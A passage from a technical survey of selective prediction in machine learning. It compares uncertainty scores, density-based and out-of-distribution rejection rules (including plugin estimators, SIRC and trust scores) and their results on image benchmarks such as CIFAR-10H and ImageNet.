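The variance grows more than twentyfold, but the likely values are as concentrated as before. For someone who needs a plausible outcome, such as one of the two paths around an obstacle, the prediction at x = 2 is no vaguer than at x = 0.

The case against entropy is weaker, although Goring and colleagues expected it to misrank such inputs too. Two equal peaks that hardly overlap have 0.69 nats more entropy than one alone, however far apart they are, so entropy is almost the same at x = 0 and x = 2. A stronger objection is that the tails of a distribution can change its entropy a great deal even when its shape near the mode stays the same.

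Goring and colleagues compared the uncertainty measures in a test of selective prediction. They simulated three kinds of data, in which the target's distribution was normal, skewed or two-peaked. Each data set had 1,000 training and 500 test examples. An ensemble of ten models, each combining three normal distributions, predicted the mode. The loss was the log of the true density at the true mode minus the log of that density at the predicted value, so it was zero for a perfect prediction. They drew a risk-coverage curve for each measure and repeated the experiment 20 times.

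Global QUEST had the best results on all three kinds of data, ahead of variance, entropy and local QUEST. However, in this version of the test, every measure had access to the true distribution. QUEST's total uncertainty is the length of the true highest density region, increased according to how far the model's distribution differs from the true one. A deployed rejector cannot calculate that difference.

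When Goring and colleagues replaced the true distribution with that of the best-fitting ensemble member, global QUEST lost its lead and fell behind on the normal and skewed data, and it kept only a slight lead on the data with two peaks. Local QUEST performed about as well as variance and entropy. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer QUEST in practice, except perhaps for targets with several likely values. The example with two peaks still shows that variance is a poor guide for a model that predicts the mode.

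### Which methods detect which errors

The table compares three kinds of score on the cases above and on a sparse region where the relation changes, a case in which density has the advantage. "Local residuals" means a noise estimate that a flexible second model learns from held-out errors near the input. The table assumes enough held-out examples to make this estimate reliable everywhere except in the two sparse regions.

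| Case | Density or distance | Disagreement between models | Local residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy target in a dense region | Missed | Missed once data are plentiful | Caught |
| Activity cliff | Missed | Caught if the models differ there | Caught if known neighbours already show sharp changes |
| Missing variable that varied in training | Missed | Missed once data are plentiful | Caught |
| Missing variable that was constant in training | Missed | Missed | Missed |
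| Model too simple | Missed | Missed if all the models share the restriction | Caught |
| Sparse region where the relation changes | Caught | Caught if the models differ there | Missed if the nearest residuals are small |
| Sparse region where the prediction is right | Rejected needlessly | Accepted if the models agree there | Accepted if the nearest residuals are small |

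## Rules that use both density and predictive uncertainty

The simplest rule sets a separate threshold on each score and withholds the prediction if either the input density or the top class probability is below its threshold. DDU's two scores, feature density and softmax entropy, suit this rule. Separate thresholds also show why a prediction was withheld, which helps if a novel input should prompt someone to check the camera while an ambiguous one should go to a second reader.

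Rejections by either threshold count toward the same total. If each threshold rejects 5% of ordinary inputs, together they reject between 5% and 10%, depending on how many inputs fail both. Someone who wants 95% coverage can reject the remaining 5% on density alone, on confidence alone, or on any mix of the two. Held-out data from the training distribution can show which mix leaves the fewest errors on ordinary inputs, but not how many foreign inputs each mix would let through.

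Separate thresholds also do not combine evidence, so an input that is slightly unusual and slightly ambiguous can pass both tests even if the two risks together justify rejecting it.

### The optimal rule for errors and foreign inputs

*Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) combines the two risks by assigning a penalty to each kind of mistake. The penalty is c_in for rejecting an in-distribution input, c_out for accepting an OOD input, and 1 − c_in − c_out for accepting an in-distribution input that the model misclassifies. Correct predictions and rejected OOD inputs carry no penalty.

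Let m be the top class probability at x under the training distribution. The two options at x then contribute these amounts to the total expected cost:

accepting: (1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − m) · p_in(x) + c_out · p_out(x)

rejecting: c_in · p_in(x)

The best rejector takes the cheaper option at every input. Dividing both lines by p_in(x), and writing r for the likelihood ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), gives the rule to reject if

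(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − m) + c_out · r > c_in

Where the training density is zero, rejecting costs nothing, so the rule always rejects.

If c_out is zero, the second term disappears and the model rejects when 1 − m > c_in/(1 − c_in), which is Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, misclassification has no penalty and the model rejects when r > c_in/c_out. Narasimhan and colleagues call this case density-based rejection. It thresholds the training density alone only if p_out is constant, as Bishop's method assumes.

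With both costs at 0.1, the model rejects when 0.8(1 − m) + 0.1r exceeds 0.1:

| m | r | 0.8(1 − m) | 0.1r | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.050 | accept |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.320 | 0.005 | 0.325 | reject |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.008 | 0.200 | 0.208 | reject |
| 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.124 | reject |

The input with m = 0.6 is ambiguous, and the one with m = 0.99 is probably foreign. In the last row, neither term reaches 0.1 alone, but their sum does.

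The rule is equivalent to a confidence threshold that rises with the likelihood ratio r. With these costs, the model accepts an input only if its confidence m is at least 0.875 + 0.125r. The threshold is 0.875 where foreign inputs never occur (r = 0) and 0.95 at r = 0.6. When r exceeds 1, the threshold is above 1, so the model rejects the input regardless of its confidence.

No pair of separate thresholds can reproduce the optimal rule. On a chart with 1 − m on one axis and r on the other, that rule accepts inputs inside a triangle, while two thresholds accept inputs inside a rectangle. Thresholds of 0.125 and 1 would accept the input in the last row of the table, which the optimal rule rejects. Halving both thresholds fits the rectangle inside the triangle, but the model then rejects an input with m = 0.9 and r = 0.1, which the optimal rule accepts because its sum is only 0.09.

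A user may find it easier to fix the share of inputs to reject than to set c_in and c_out. The rule keeps its form, but the user has to tune one constant until the rejector rejects that share. The weight on r then also depends on how often foreign inputs will occur in use, because each one rejected counts towards the share.

### Why the top class probability is not enough

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, proves that a threshold on m alone can be arbitrarily wrong when new classes appear. The proof covers only whether the model rejects inputs from the new class and leaves out errors on the known classes.

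Suppose a classifier has learned cats and dogs, and foxes turn up later. Training data contain no foxes, so the best the classifier can do is learn the probabilities of cat and dog given that the animal is not a fox. It therefore divides both true probabilities by 1 minus the probability of a fox:

| Input | True probability of cat, dog, fox | Classifier's probability of cat, dog |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5 |
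| B | 0.005, 0.005, 0.99 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| C | 0.009, 0.001, 0.99 | 0.9, 0.1 |

Any threshold on m treats A and B alike, although B is almost certainly a fox and A almost certainly is not. Ranking the three by m also puts C as the safest.

The optimal rule rejects an input when the probability of a fox is above t. Narasimhan and colleagues show that this is the same as rejecting when the classifier's top probability is more than 1/(1 − t) times the true top probability. With t = 0.5, the rule rejects C because 0.9 is more than twice 0.009, and accepts A because 0.5 is less than twice 0.495. For a given true top probability, higher classifier confidence therefore makes rejection more likely, whereas the usual threshold rejects inputs with low confidence.

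To prove that the disagreement can be total, they make all known classes equally likely at every input. The classifier's top probability is then the same everywhere, so a fixed threshold either accepts everything or rejects everything. If it accepts everything, suppose that nearly all inputs belong to the new class, and the optimal rule rejects them all. If it rejects everything, suppose that almost none do, and the optimal rule accepts them all. (The printed proof swaps "accept" and "reject", but the disagreement is the same.)

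The proof shows that the threshold isn't guaranteed to work, even when the classifier's probabilities are exactly right for the classes it was trained on. These distributions were constructed to make the threshold fail, so how often it fails in practice remains unknown from the proof. Narasimhan and colleagues add that the largest logit can also fail, because it contains no information about p_out either.

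### Estimating the rule without foreign examples

The optimal rule needs m and r, but nobody knows p_out in advance. When only in-distribution data are available, Narasimhan and colleagues replace m with the network's top class probability and 1/r with any OOD score that is high for familiar inputs. For the OOD score, they tried the L1 norm of the feature vector (the sum of its absolute values) and a residual score based on the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features.

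Using estimates provably increases the loss by at most four times the sum of two average errors, one in the class probabilities and one in p_in/(p_in + p_out). This bound guarantees a small increase only if both errors are small, and measuring the second error requires foreign inputs.

A threshold on a single score depends only on how the score ranks inputs, but a sum also depends on the scale of each term. For example, if an OOD score of 20 stands in for 1/r, then r = 0.05. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the ranking unchanged but reduce r to 0.005, so the term that uses r would have a tenth of its former weight.

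### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis had already combined the same kinds of score in 2022, in a method called SIRC. SIRC multiplies where the optimal rule adds. With the top class probability as the confidence score, it rejects if

(1 − m) · (1 + e^(−(a·s + b))) > t

Here s is the OOD score, again high for familiar inputs, a and b are constants that set where and how sharply s takes effect, and t is the threshold. For a familiar input the second factor is close to 1, so SIRC behaves like an ordinary threshold on m. As s falls, the factor grows and magnifies the classifier's existing uncertainty.

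SIRC multiplies 1 − m by a factor that depends on how strange the input is, so it rejects a confident prediction only if that factor is large. With t = 0.125, an input with m = 0.99 needs a factor of 12.5 before SIRC rejects it, and one with m = 0.999 needs a factor of 125. At m = 1 the product is zero however strange the input is, whereas the optimal rule in the example rejects every input with r above 1. Narasimhan and colleagues conclude that SIRC is in general suboptimal, including for the slightly different objective that Xia and Bouganis use, which fixes the share of in-distribution inputs that the model must accept.

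They compared the two forms using the same scores in each. Half of the test inputs were OOD, and accepting one carried three times the penalty of an ordinary misclassification. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, with both penalties included in the risk, so lower is better. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the additive form beat SIRC on all five OOD sets in the main comparison, whichever OOD score they used. When the OOD inputs were images of house numbers, for example, the area was 0.307 for the top class probability, 0.258 for SIRC with the residual score and 0.205 for the additive form.

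The results on ImageNet were mixed. The table shows four of the eight OOD sets:

| OOD images | Top class probability | SIRC, L1 norm | Additive, L1 norm | SIRC, residual | Additive, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.234 | 0.229 | 0.257 | 0.198 | 0.170 |
| CelebA | 0.241 | 0.248 | 0.337 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.226 | 0.270 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.333 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

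With the residual score, the additive form had the lowest area on five of the eight sets, but on the other three it did worse than the top class probability alone. With the L1 norm, it did worse than the top class probability on all eight. Narasimhan and colleagues explain that the OOD scores were not very effective on the sets where the method did not help.

SIRC gained less than the additive form from a good OOD score, but it also lost less from a bad one. With the L1 norm, SIRC's area was never more than 0.007 above that of the top class probability, while the additive form's area was up to 0.096 above. This follows from the formulas, since a misleading OOD score can make SIRC reject a confident prediction only if the score is extreme. Someone who cannot check the OOD score on realistic foreign inputs may therefore do better with SIRC, even though its formula is suboptimal.

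### Learning the ratio from unlabelled inputs

A system in use collects unlabelled inputs, some of them foreign. Narasimhan and colleagues use such a mixture to estimate r directly. They train the network to classify the labelled data and, with an additional output, to tell labelled training inputs from the mixture. That output yields q(x), the density of the mixture divided by the training density. If a share π of the mixture is ordinary, then

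r(x) = (q(x) − π) / (1 − π)

To estimate π, they average q over a few inputs that are certainly not foreign, since r is zero there and q equals π.

If 90% of the mixture is ordinary and q = 1.1 at some input, then r = (1.1 − 0.9)/0.1 = 2. If the network had estimated q as 1.0, r would be 1. The rarer foreign inputs are in the mixture, the more the formula magnifies errors in q.

On CIFAR-100, the approach had the lowest area on five of six OOD sets when the foreign inputs in the mixture came from the same source as those in the test, even when they made up only 10% of the mixture. When they came from a different source, it did worse on three of five sets than the better of the two additive rejectors trained without foreign images. On house numbers, its area was 0.289, compared with 0.205 for the residual score. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the worse results to poor estimates of the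 ratio.

Li and colleagues found the same dependence on the choice of foreign examples. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". The network assigned bottles and cans to "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

They also tested outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give equal probabilities to all classes on a set of foreign images, so that one threshold on its confidence can catch both kinds of input. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this improved detection on most sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered images of the known classes. Training a model this way to detect more foreign inputs can make it fail on unusual inputs that it would otherwise have classified correctly.

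### The trust score

The trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues proposed in 2018, needs no foreign examples and ignores the classifier's confidence. It asks whether the training data near the input support the predicted label:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest training example, after removing a set share of the examples in that class's sparsest regions. This keeps a few dogs mislabelled as cats from counting as evidence for "cat". A low score is a reason to reject the prediction.

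Suppose all cats lie at 0 on a line and all dogs at 10. If the classifier labels an input at 2 a cat, the score is 8/2 = 4. If it labels the same input a dog, the score is 2/8 = 0.25, however confident the classifier is. An input at 5 scores 1 under either label. The score can therefore identify ambiguous inputs and predictions that disagree with nearby training labels, which a density score cannot do.

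The score is a weaker test of novelty. Very far from the data, the distances to all classes become nearly equal and the score approaches 1, as it does for an ambiguous input. With cats at 0 and dogs at 10, an input at −100 has a score for "cat" of 110/100 = 1.1. An input at −10 is as far from the cats as the dogs are, but its score is 20/10 = 2. That is higher than the 6.5/3.5 = 1.9 for an input at 3.5. The ratio discards the absolute distance, so a rejector that must catch inputs on the far side of a class needs a separate limit on the distance itself.

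### A density ratio that does not measure sparsity

Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, also reject by a ratio of densities, but theirs compares the data distribution P with an idealised input distribution Q, chosen so that an already trained model would have a low average loss on it. A penalty of strength λ on the divergence between Q and P keeps Q from collapsing onto the easiest inputs. The model rejects an input x if the ratio ρ(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is at or below a threshold τ.

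If the penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the solution is

ρ(x) = e^(−L(x)/λ) / Z

where L(x) is the model's expected loss at x and Z is the average of the numerator over the data. The ratio falls as the expected loss rises, so ρ(x) ≤ τ means the same as L(x) ≥ −λ · log(τZ). The rejector is a threshold on expected loss, and Soen and colleagues prove that it can reproduce Chow's rule when the model's probabilities are correct.

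Another divergence, Pearson's χ², gives a straight line instead of an exponential if λ is large enough:

ρ(x) = 1 + (average of L − L(x)) / λ

Suppose half of the inputs have an expected loss of 0.1 and half have 0.5, and λ = 1. Both formulas give a ratio of about 1.2 for the first half and 0.8 for the second. The formulas rank inputs identically, and in the experiments they differed only in the range of coverage that thresholds between 0 and 1 could reach.

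Neither formula contains p(x), because rarity affects Q and P equally and cancels in their ratio. An input a thousand times rarer than another therefore has the same ratio if its expected loss is the same.

Soen and colleagues estimate the expected loss from the model's own class probabilities after temperature scaling. With the log loss they used, the estimate is the entropy of those probabilities. If a network gives one of two classes a probability of 0.99 on an input far from its training data, the entropy is 0.056 nats and the ratio is high, so the model accepts the input. Soen and colleagues list this reliance on the model's probabilities as a limitation, and it means the method belongs with uncertainty modelling despite its name.

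The method was competitive with or better than four existing methods at rejecting uncertain predictions on gas-sensor readings, smartphone recordings of human activity and handwritten digits, though methods that trained the predictor and rejector together could do better on digits when 25% of the training labels were wrong. Fitting the ratio on the digits took about half an hour for all five splits of the data, and after that, changing the coverage only required changing τ. A competing method could take two hours for one split at one rejection cost. None of these tests included foreign inputs.

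### Weighting noise and regret

A user may want to limit both the average loss on accepted inputs and the part of it that a better model could have avoided. Paplhám and colleagues prove what the best selector looks like in that case. Write A(x) for the noise, the expected loss of the best possible prediction, and E(x) for the regret. Among all selectors that keep the selective risk and the average regret on accepted inputs below given limits, the one with the highest coverage accepts x if

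(1 − λ) · A(x) + λ · E(x) ≤ τ

for some λ between 1/2 and 1.

The proof treats each limit as a budget with a price. Accepting an input adds A + E to the risk and E to the regret. If v and w are the prices of the two budgets, accepting is worthwhile when

v · (A + E) + w · E ≤ 1

Dividing by 2v + w gives the rule, with λ = (v + w)/(2v + w). A limit that does not bind has a multiplier of zero. If only the risk limit binds, λ is 1/2 and the selector thresholds total uncertainty, as in Chow's rule. If only the regret limit binds, λ is 1 and the noise term drops out, as in the rule of Franc and Paplham. The weight on regret is never below the weight on noise, because regret counts towards both limits. Applying the limits to averages over accepted inputs changes the threshold but not the form of the rule.

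Paplhám and colleagues give an example with two images under the log loss. The first is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the classifier predicts exactly that, so A = 0.69 and E = 0. The second is certainly a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so A = 0 and E = 0.60. The rule rejects the first image before the second when λ = 1/2, but the order reverses when λ is above about 0.54.

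The theorem assumes that A and E are known. Paplhám and colleagues tested how well estimates work instead, using fourteen methods on images with several human labels each. Each method rejected inputs by thresholding weighted sums of its estimates of A and E. They defined the Pareto gap as the distance between the combinations of coverage, risk and regret that a method reaches this way and the best achievable ones, scaled so that 0 is optimal and 1 is random rejection.

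Most of these data sets could not be used to tell whether separate estimates help, because the true risk and the true regret ranked the images in much the same order, which makes a single score nearly optimal for every pair of limits. On CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, the true risk and the true regret had a correlation of 0.87. A high correlation between a method's two estimates therefore does not necessarily mean that the method failed to separate them, although earlier work had interpreted it that way.

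Risk and regret clearly differed on two data sets, Pig and Treeversity#6. On these, the best weighted sum's gap was only 4% and 9% smaller, respectively, than the best single estimate's (median over methods). The remaining gaps were 0.40 and 0.28. These gains are optimistic because Paplhám and colleagues chose the weights on the test set.

DDU is the most direct test of adding density to predictive uncertainty, because its epistemic estimate is the negative log density of the features. Combining this with DDU's other estimate reduced the gap by 7% on Pig, 16% on Treeversity#6 and 17% on CIFAR-10H, a larger gain than for most methods. Density therefore added information that the other estimate lacked, but the remaining gaps of 0.40, 0.28 and 0.26 were almost exactly the median for all methods.

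### When adding scores helps

In 2025, Li and colleagues tested Hybrid-Add, a baseline that normalises the Mahalanobis score and the top class probability and adds them. For some networks, it detected textures better than either score alone, but it had no clear advantage on the plants and animals of iNaturalist or on ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate method that also combines features and logits, did not consistently beat the single scores either.

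The gain from adding two scores is unreliable. Suppose, for example, that both scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that the first is 2 higher on average for OOD inputs, which gives it an AUROC of 0.92. If the second score is independent of the first and separates the groups equally well, their sum has an AUROC of 0.98. If the second score is pure noise, the AUROC falls to 0.84, and if it is a copy of the first, the AUROC stays at 0.92. A fixed sum therefore helps only when both scores are informative and tend to fail on different inputs, which depends on the OOD inputs.

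Scores from the same network often fail on the same inputs because they depend on the same features. For example, if those features do not separate dogs from cats, reweighting the scores will not help. Adding a density score from a separate network might help if that network has learned the difference.

Hybrid-Add's results do not contradict the optimal joint rule, because Li and colleagues measured only OOD detection. Rejecting ambiguous photographs that the classifier would mislabel does not improve the OOD detection score.

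## Comparative tests on image benchmarks

A method that detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs well does not necessarily rank its own errors well, so recent benchmarks test the same methods on several tasks. Two benchmarks from 2026 include methods based on feature density. Hofman and colleagues tested selective prediction and OOD detection, and Paplhám and colleagues added a direct test of regret. The second benchmark uses the first one's code and, on CIFAR-10, most of its trained networks, so the two are not independent evidence.

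### Selective prediction and OOD detection on ImageNet

Hofman and colleagues started every method from the same ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it for 20 more epochs. They repeated this three times. For selective prediction, they rejected images in order of total uncertainty and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate, where higher is better. For OOD detection, they used each method's epistemic estimate. The near OOD sets were NINCO and SSB-hard, which contains classes that closely resemble ImageNet's. The far OOD sets were Textures and iNaturalist.

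| Method | Selective prediction (area) | Near OOD (AUROC) | Far OOD (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| PostNet | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

Only six of the 23 alternatives beat the single network at selective prediction, and the best, the deep ensemble, raised the area by 0.008. This gain may not come from a better ranking, because the area also rises with the accuracy of the predictions. A network that is right on 80% of images has an area of 0.80 if it rejects at random and 0.979 if it rejects in the ideal order. At 82% accuracy, these become 0.82 and 0.983.

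DDU's 0.928 reflects its softmax entropy, which the benchmark used for selective prediction, rather than its feature density, which the benchmark used only for OOD detection. Similarly, the benchmark used PostNet's top class probability for selective prediction, although PostNet derives its class probabilities from densities.

The deep ensemble, DDU and several other methods clearly beat the single network at far OOD detection. On the near sets, however, DDU scored almost 0.10 below the single network. This fits the earlier finding that a classifier's features can place unfamiliar animals among the known ones, where density is high.

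PostNet had the lowest AUROC of all methods on both the near and the far sets, possibly in part because it had to fit a density for each of 1,000 classes in only 16 dimensions. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, its AUROC on the far sets was 0.887, close to the single network's 0.912. The natural posterior network, a successor that also uses a normalizing flow, scored 0.220 on the same sets, so it usually ranked images from the far sets as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. Flows trained on pixels made the same error with images of house numbers.

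Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for users who need good results on every task, and DDU for those who lack the compute for them. On ImageNet, an ensemble took about 25 hours to train and a single model about three. DDU's near-OOD result is a reason not to use it if out-of-distribution inputs are likely to resemble the training classes. Ensembles can also need fewer resources if their members share most of their weights. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach performs comparably to a full ensemble, with less than 1% more parameters than a single model.

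### Different scores from the same predictions

The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. For each class, it records the lowest and highest probability that any network gives. Its epistemic estimate is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible for class probabilities within those limits. Changing only the score raised the near AUROC from 0.783 to 0.800.

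The choice of score can have a much larger effect. Hofman and colleagues also replaced the entropy-based measure of disagreement with the version for the 0/1 loss, which is zero whenever all members choose the same class. For the deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images fell from 0.901 to 0.799. For SNGP on ImageNet, the AUROC for detecting NINCO images fell from 0.822 to 0.520. Switching total uncertainty from the entropy-based version to the 0/1-loss version made little difference to selective prediction for most methods.

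In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two representations on 14 benchmarks with six kinds of model. From each set of predictions, they computed three measures for an ensemble and three for a credal set, the kind of set that the credal wrapper builds. Neither representation was better under every measure, and the differences were clearer in out-of-distribution detection than in selective prediction.

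The ranking of methods by OOD detection therefore depends partly on the formula used to compute each method's score. A user who already has an ensemble should compare several scores on it before training anything new.

### Measuring regret with repeated labels

Paplhám and colleagues calculate regret by taking the shares of people's labels, about fifty per image on CIFAR-10H, as the true class probabilities.

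Suppose 40 of 50 people label an image "cat" and 10 label it "dog", while the classifier gives the two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Under the log loss, the classifier's expected loss is −0.8 log 0.6 − 0.2 log 0.4, or 0.592 nats. The best possible prediction, 0.8 and 0.2, has an expected loss of 0.500. The regret is the difference, 0.092 nats. With only one label, the loss would be 0.511 for "cat" or 0.916 for "dog", and neither figure separates noise from regret.

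When the regret for every test image is known, one can reject images in order of an uncertainty score and plot the average regret of those that remain. Paplhám and colleagues scaled the area under this curve, and the corresponding area for selective prediction, so that 0 represents the ideal order and 1 a random order. Unlike the unscaled area in the ImageNet benchmark, the scaled areas measure the ranking separately from the quality of the predictions.

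The tests also used APPA-REAL, a set of face images with several guesses of each person's age, and eight image collections from the DCIC suite, including plankton, tree species and microscope images of mouse bone.

### Agreement between the tasks

Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods (fifteen on DCIC) by how well their epistemic estimates performed on each task. The table shows how closely the ranking by regret matched the other rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relation.

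| Data | Near OOD detection | Far OOD detection | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| DCIC (median) | – | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.92 |

With fourteen methods, a correlation below 0.53 cannot be distinguished from zero at the 5% level. Among the OOD correlations, only 0.64 exceeds this threshold, and it depends on the training labels. When the networks for APPA-REAL learned from one age per face instead of all the age guesses, the two correlations fell to 0.17 and 0.02.

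On CIFAR-10H, the regret rankings from two training runs correlated at 0.93, so random variation between runs does not explain the weak agreement there. The DCIC medians leave out three collections whose regret rankings were unstable. The correlations with OOD detection on CIFAR-10H also depend on the choice of loss, and ranged from 0.22 to 0.53 with the Brier loss or the 0/1 loss.

Selective prediction agrees with the regret task because expected loss and regret rank the images similarly in most of these collections. Their rank correlation on CIFAR-10H was 0.99, compared with 0.87 between regret and noise alone. The agreement can disappear when most of the loss is noise. On Treeversity#6, one of the tree collections, only 23% of the loss was regret when networks learned from all the labels, and the two tasks' rankings had a correlation of 0.25.

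According to Paplhám and colleagues, an earlier benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) evaluated nineteen methods on OOD detection, selective prediction, calibration and the estimation of label noise, and found that different methods were best at different tasks. Mucsányi and colleagues also found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and concluded that both estimates were measuring the same thing. That conclusion is doubtful because the true quantities are themselves correlated.

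### Where density-based methods rank

The next table gives ranks among the fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, with 1 as the best. Here DDU uses its feature density as the score on every task. SWAG samples networks using weight snapshots taken during extra training. An evidential network directly predicts a distribution over class probabilities.

| Method | Near OOD | Far OOD | Selective prediction | Regret |
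|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDU | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| SNGP | 12 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| PostNet | 6 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| Natural posterior network | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| SWAG | 11 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Choosing a method by OOD detection would rule out SWAG, one of the best methods for ranking errors. But a method can rank its errors well and still predict badly. The evidential network ranked its regret best, yet its accepted predictions had the highest average regret of all fourteen methods over the whole range of coverage. SWAG had the lowest average regret on this unscaled measure, followed by SNGP, the deep ensemble and DDU. A user who wants few errors among the accepted predictions needs to know the unscaled regret as well as how well the method ranks errors.

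DDU also allows a direct comparison of density with class probabilities from the same network. On CIFAR-10H, its density had a scaled area of 0.479 for selective prediction under log loss, compared with 0.552 for its softmax entropy. Density was also better at ranking regret, at 0.438 compared with 0.520. Across two tasks and three losses, density was better in five of the six comparisons. This is good evidence that feature density can help find errors even on ordinary test images. One likely reason is that ambiguous images lie between the class clusters, where density is low, so density partly measures ambiguity.

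The other collections do not show the same benefit. On DCIC, DDU was the best OOD detector, with a mean AUROC of 0.921, but it came fourteenth of fifteen in the regret task, with a scaled area of 0.949, almost as bad as random rejection. On the mouse-bone images, it detected pictures from other collections, such as plankton and pigs, with an AUROC of 0.974. Its scaled area for regret was 1.184, worse than random, so its density was a misleading guide to which bone images the network would get wrong.

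DDU also came last in the regret task on APPA-REAL, where PostNet came first. DDU's Gaussians may be hard to fit on this dataset because the 4,113 training faces are spread over up to 101 ages, or about 40 faces per age. PostNet's result shows that a density-derived score can rank regret well, but PostNet did poorly on ImageNet and CIFAR-10H, so it is hard to predict when such a score will work.

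For most methods that estimate both kinds of uncertainty, total uncertainty was the better score for rejecting errors. Under the log loss on CIFAR-10H, it beat the epistemic estimate at selective prediction for twelve of the fourteen methods. For the deep ensemble, the scaled area was 0.461 with total entropy and 0.495 with mutual information, the disagreement term in the entropy decomposition. The difference was much larger under the 0/1 loss, where total uncertainty is 1 minus the top averaged class probability. There, the area was 0.275 with total uncertainty and 0.616 with the disagreement term for that loss.

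For the same twelve methods under the log loss, total uncertainty ranked regret better than epistemic estimates did, even though epistemic estimates are designed to rank regret. Regret and expected loss rank these images almost identically, so removing the noise from the score brings little benefit and can discard useful information.

### The choice of foreign images

The AUROC for OOD detection depends on which OOD images the experimenters choose. In the ImageNet benchmark, the deep ensemble scored 0.717 on SSB-hard and 0.849 on NINCO, although both are near-OOD sets. It scored 0.825 and 0.815 on the two far-OOD sets, lower than on NINCO. Replacing one set would change the averages and perhaps the ranking of the methods.

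Foreign images can also differ from the training data in ways that do not affect the prediction. For APPA-REAL, Paplhám and colleagues collected drawings, dolls and animals that a face detector had mistaken for human faces. A linear classifier trained on both these images and APPA-REAL faces separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.983, while the fourteen methods scored only 0.480 to 0.675. But the same kind of classifier also separated APPA-REAL faces from real photographed faces from the other source, with an AUROC of 0.936. The features therefore encode an image's source as well as its subject, so a detector can score well by recognising the source, even when the age of the face is just as easy to estimate.

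These tests use equal numbers of ordinary and foreign images and do not count the errors that rejection prevents, so they do not measure how much a rejector would help in use. Estimating that benefit for a particular application requires knowing how often each kind of foreign input occurs there.

### People's labels as the true distribution

The regret results depend on treating human disagreement as the true p(y|x), and estimating it from a limited number of labels adds a small error. If two classes are plausible and a classifier predicts their true probabilities exactly, its measured regret will still average about 0.01 nats with fifty labels and about 0.03 with fifteen. This error is small compared with the 0.34 nats that Paplhám and colleagues measured for one CIFAR-10 network, but it matters more for a nearly perfect classifier.

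More seriously, labellers can disagree because they don't know the answer. If half of them mistake one tree species for another, the benchmark records an even split, although the species is certain. A classifier that identifies the species correctly then has high measured regret. Hofman and colleagues, who use some of the same data, treat labelling as part of the process that generates the data and set aside the labellers' own uncertainty. This is reasonable for predicting what people will say, but less so for identifying the tree.

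Measured regret includes all avoidable error, whether from too little data, an overly simple model or poor training. It is therefore a stricter test than ensemble disagreement, which misses errors that all members share. But it cannot show how much of the regret came from a lack of nearby training data, which density is supposed to indicate.

### Sparse regions within the training distribution

Density-based rejection and uncertainty modelling should differ most on inputs from sparse parts of the training distribution, so a benchmark comparing them there needs such inputs in its test set. CIFAR-10 has no rare classes because every class has the same number of images. Selective prediction on its test set therefore mostly measures how well a score finds ambiguous images.

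Some of the data in these benchmarks are less evenly spread across classes. About 70% of the mouse-bone images belong to one of three classes. The iNaturalist collection covers 8,142 species, and the number of images of each depends on how often people see it in the wild. Hofman and colleagues use this collection only as a source of foreign images. Training on it and comparing errors on common and rare species would test the effect of sparse data more directly. Neither benchmark reports results by the amount of training data near each image. The example with three regions on one line includes a sparse region, but it is not an image problem.

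In the closest image experiment, Paplhám and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on random training sets of different sizes and measured how well disagreement under Monte Carlo dropout ranked the regret. With 2,000 labels, the average regret was 2.19 nats and the scaled area was 0.753. With 10,000 labels, the regret fell to 0.59 and the area to 0.448. The uncertainty estimate was least reliable when data were scarcest and errors largest. The experiment reduced the data everywhere, so it does not show whether the same happens in a sparse region of a large data set.

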